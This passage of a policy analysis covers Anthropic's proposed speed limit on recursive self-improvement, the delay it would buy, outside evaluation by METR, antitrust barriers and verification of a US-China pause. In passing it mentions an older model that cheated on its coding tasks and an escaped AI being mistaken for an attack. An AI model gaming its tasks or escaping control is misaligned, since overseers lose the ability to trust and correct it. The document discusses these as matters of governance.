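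The state newspaper Global Times gathered Chinese researchers to make the case in more detail. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, complained that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while asking Washington to deny China chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Qi reports that another commentator, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

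Anthropic's later delays count against Ma's prediction, but Xiang's complaint is harder to answer. Amodei could say that he offers cooperation on safety and wants to restrict only China's military potential, but the same chips have both civilian and military uses. A Chinese official who was convinced that AI is dangerous could still refuse a plan designed to keep China behind.

In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer attributes the Chinese foreign ministry's reaction to geopolitics and says its position could change if Chinese companies begin to see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

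### Commercial self-interest and self-regulation

Karpf, an American critic, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. He argues that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and that every part of the plan would benefit the company. He adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic listed its shares in November.

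A proposal for everyone to slow down can be a good idea even though it benefits the leader who makes it. Companies that are behind also have selfish reasons to resist a slowdown, but Altman supported this one while his was. Karpf raises a more serious objection, that the AI industry should not shape its own rules. He cites Lina Khan, who thinks the Federal Trade Commission could be much more aggressive in holding the industry liable for harm.

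Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, partly answers this objection. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says a federal law should mostly set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further. He also says complying with it should not protect a company from being sued if it fails to take reasonable care. A company that only wanted rules written for its own convenience would probably ask for the opposite.

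### The proposed speed limit

The November essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The law would also set capability thresholds that a model could not pass without matching improvements in safety and security.

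The most original proposal is Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement. AI has long done routine work in AI research, such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build its own successor, without any human intervening or understanding what was happening. Amodei thinks this may be possible soon and that no company should do it. He therefore proposes that after training a significantly more capable model, a developer should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

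Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. It can still use a new model for safety and security work during those days. The company has also taken several other steps:

- It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It says that no incident prompted the delay, and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.
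- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters for detecting misuse improve.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from work on capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others.

Parekh reports that Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### How much time the wait would gain

A 14-day wait doesn't delay progress by 14 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose that a new model would make research g times as fast as the old one does. In a wait of w days, researchers do as much as the new model would have let them do in w/g days. The delay for each new model is therefore

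w × (1 − 1/g)

If each model makes research 20 percent faster than the last, a 14-day wait delays research by about two days and a 60-day wait by ten. If each model doubles the speed of research, the delays are seven and 30 days. The wait therefore slows research more as AI takes over more of the work, and more still if new models begin to arrive before the previous wait has ended. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

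Two analyses estimate the total effect. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) a day after the essay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so the two are not independent.

| Measure | Delay until AI does all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
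|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks (Lifland) | About 4 weeks (Lifland) | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days (Lifland) | 3.5 to 5 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days (Lifland) | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. He also generously assumes that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay alone postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the company's other research continues.

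None of these measures comes close to the year or two that Amodei wants. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85.

Lifland is more welcoming, and thinks the 14-day wait is useful partly as practice. But he believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume only if the negotiations failed and Beijing seemed determined to race. Amodei rejects a pause, and seems to think careful work could make the risks very small much sooner. Their disagreement about how long alignment will take matters more than the difference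 between 14 days and 60, because tighter chip controls and a modest speed limit might provide an extra year of research, but no American policy can provide ten without China's cooperation.

### What it costs to go first

A six-week delay is substantial for a company whose American competitors are rarely more than a few months behind. Amodei also says that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The company loses less than six weeks if its other research continues, but it also gives up revenue by holding back new models.

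Investors could punish such decisions. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week after the September essay. Anthropic's own shares had dipped below their offer price shortly before the November announcement. On the morning of the announcement they were up about 8 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders make any delay impossible.

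The same article notes that Anthropic's wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the difference to the pressure to keep up. Anthropic is doing less than it thinks safe because its competitors have not agreed to wait longer too, much as the competitor clause in its safety policy allows. Its wait also delays dangerous AI only until another company builds it. If OpenAI were four weeks behind and did not wait, the delay would be at most four weeks.

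Countries face a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that domestic pacing rules can increase global risk when they slow the leader mainly in the later stages of rapid progress, because the follower can then catch up when both have very powerful AI. A waiting period has this drawback because it slows progress most when AI contributes most to research. This makes it a good brake, but it could also lead to a very close race with China at the worst time, unless China had to slow down too.

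### Whether outsiders can check

Anyone can see whether Anthropic has released a model, but its other promises depend on events inside the company. An evaluator with employee-like access could check most of the 14-day wait by reading the records of which models researchers used, and when. The evaluator would still need to judge whether a new model advances the frontier and whether a given task counts as safety work. For example, if a researcher uses the new model to find out why an older one cheated on its coding tasks, the fix might also make the next model a better programmer.

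Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would have without AI's help. The finding is directly relevant to the speed limit, and outsiders could hardly have produced it without inside access to the company.

It doesn't show that METR would catch Anthropic breaking a promise, or publicise it. Karpf notes that bank supervisors, Amodei's precedent for the idea, have power because the government requires banks to admit them. He expects poorly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at the companies they watch, and compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. The arrangement is still much better than no access. A law could fix its main weakness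 by preventing developers from dismissing their evaluators and by funding them through an industry-wide levy.

Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. A cap should be easier to check than a waiting period, because inspectors can count chips and the hours they run. They would still need to tell research apart from use by customers.

### Competition law

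American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic privately agreed to release no new models for six months, a court might see them as a cartel, even if their reasons were good. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

A company can give outside evaluators access to its models, publish its safety methods or delay its own model without making an agreement with a rival. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption or new legislation before addressing safety. He is right about these measures, so antitrust law is a poor reason to delay them. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma need assurances such as a promise to slow down only if competitors do the same, and such a promise could look like an invitation to collude.

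Congress could solve the antitrust problem by limiting the pace of development for every company, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It could also exempt specified safety agreements. Leicht thinks the government would have to remove the legal barriers and then write the industry's consensus into law, so that no company could defect. He also reports that some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating. If they are right, a government that believes a slowdown would help China could prevent one even if every developer wanted it.

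### Cheating between countries

No court could enforce an agreement between the United States and China to pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that such an agreement would hold only while each country had time to respond to a secret advance by the other. This time shrinks even if both countries comply, because they keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret project could move faster each year.

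Suppose that when a pause begins, a hidden project would need 12 months to gain an advantage that the other country couldn't answer. If the computing power available to such a project doubles every year, a project started one year into the pause would need six months, and one started after two years would need three. If it takes four months in total for inspectors to find the project and the other country to respond, the pause stops being safe after about 19 months. To keep it safe for longer, the countries would have to limit chips as well as models, or inspectors would have to find hidden projects faster.

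The paper applies its test to Plan A, a proposal that Lifland supports. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. With the example's numbers, a five-year pause would fail long before it ended.

Singer calls the science of verification "nascent". Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement asking for the tools needed to pace automated AI research, and he thinks verification is essential to pacing it. More research would help, but the American and Chinese governments would also have to let each other inspect their AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which most of the inspections are of the United States. In it, an American company has automated nearly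 all remote work, the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if development continues. The two countries agree to let China check that American progress is slow.

The side with more computing power could gain more from cheating on an agreement to slow down. That side is currently the United States, which has a large lead in chips, though American politicians usually ask whether China would cheat. To reassure Beijing, inspections would have to cover the data centres of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which those companies and the Pentagon would strongly object to.

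The two governments could agree to inspections without liking each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would hold back because it was confident enough that the other was constrained. The Cold War arms treaties worked in much the same way.

### Permanent second place

Even perfect verification would not give China a reason to sign an agreement to slow down, because if both countries slowed down equally, the United States would stay ahead for as long as the agreement lasted. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to encourage a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China's AI development. The most obvious way to do that is to restrict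 China's supply of computing power.

Such a threat works by making the alternative to a deal worse. Suppose Beijing values catching up at 100, the secure second place offered by a deal at 40, and falling far behind at 10. If it thinks it has an even chance of catching up without a deal, racing is worth 55 on average, and it refuses. If throttling would cut that chance to 20 percent, racing is worth only 28, and it should accept.

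The threat could fail in three ways. In the same example, China will keep racing despite the threat if it would rather take almost any risk than accept second place, and so values second place at 20. It may also doubt that the US would follow through, since Nvidia already has permission to sell it some advanced chips. Or it may expect the throttling to continue whatever it signs, and so see nothing to gain by signing. The US therefore needs to pair the threat with a credible promise to end the throttling if China signs.

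*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, inspired by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would offer a way to loosen chip controls in return for assurances that inspectors could verify. This would make second place more valuable instead of only making racing less valuable. It would also shorten the American lead that Amodei wants to protect, and he asks Washington to keep its export controls in place while it negotiates. His position might make sense as an opening demand, but it can't be the final terms if Goldstein and Salib are right about China.

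It is unclear whether Washington will make deals with China or firmly enforce its technology controls. Rhodium Group describes this choice in *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of the controls, and thinks a middle path is more likely. Partly enforced controls would be a weak threat and would leave Washington less to offer China in a deal.

### Talks with China and the Manchester Compact

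Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, but neither government officially announced any concrete agreement before Trump left, according to ITIF's *Trump Should Judge Every Deal With China by One Question* (2026). Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues expected little agreement on AI (*AI Safety*, 2026). Campbell also thought a sweeping deal to slow AI was unlikely, but saw an opening for cooperation on AI's most dangerous risks (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026).

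The visit did produce a narrow result. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei applauds the White House for taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports Bessent saying in early October that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China, so at least part of this was still a plan. Trump travelled to China again on 18 November (McFaul, 2026, *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*), but no agreement to slow AI is known to have followed.

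A hotline might stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI for an attack by the other, but it wouldn't slow anyone down. In September Amodei ranked the more ambitious possibilities by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. A requirement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compared this to Cold War treaties, which capped missiles but left each superpower enough to deter the other. The comparison is imperfect, because a speed limit would preserve the American lead.

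Britain is trying a broader forum, the G20, which includes both the United States and China. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Neither the United States nor China would have to accept second place to sign a compact on these subjects. The compact as announced doesn't include a speed limit, though independent checks could later help to verify one. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain may not bind the developers on its own territory, including Google DeepMind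 in London, until other countries have agreed.
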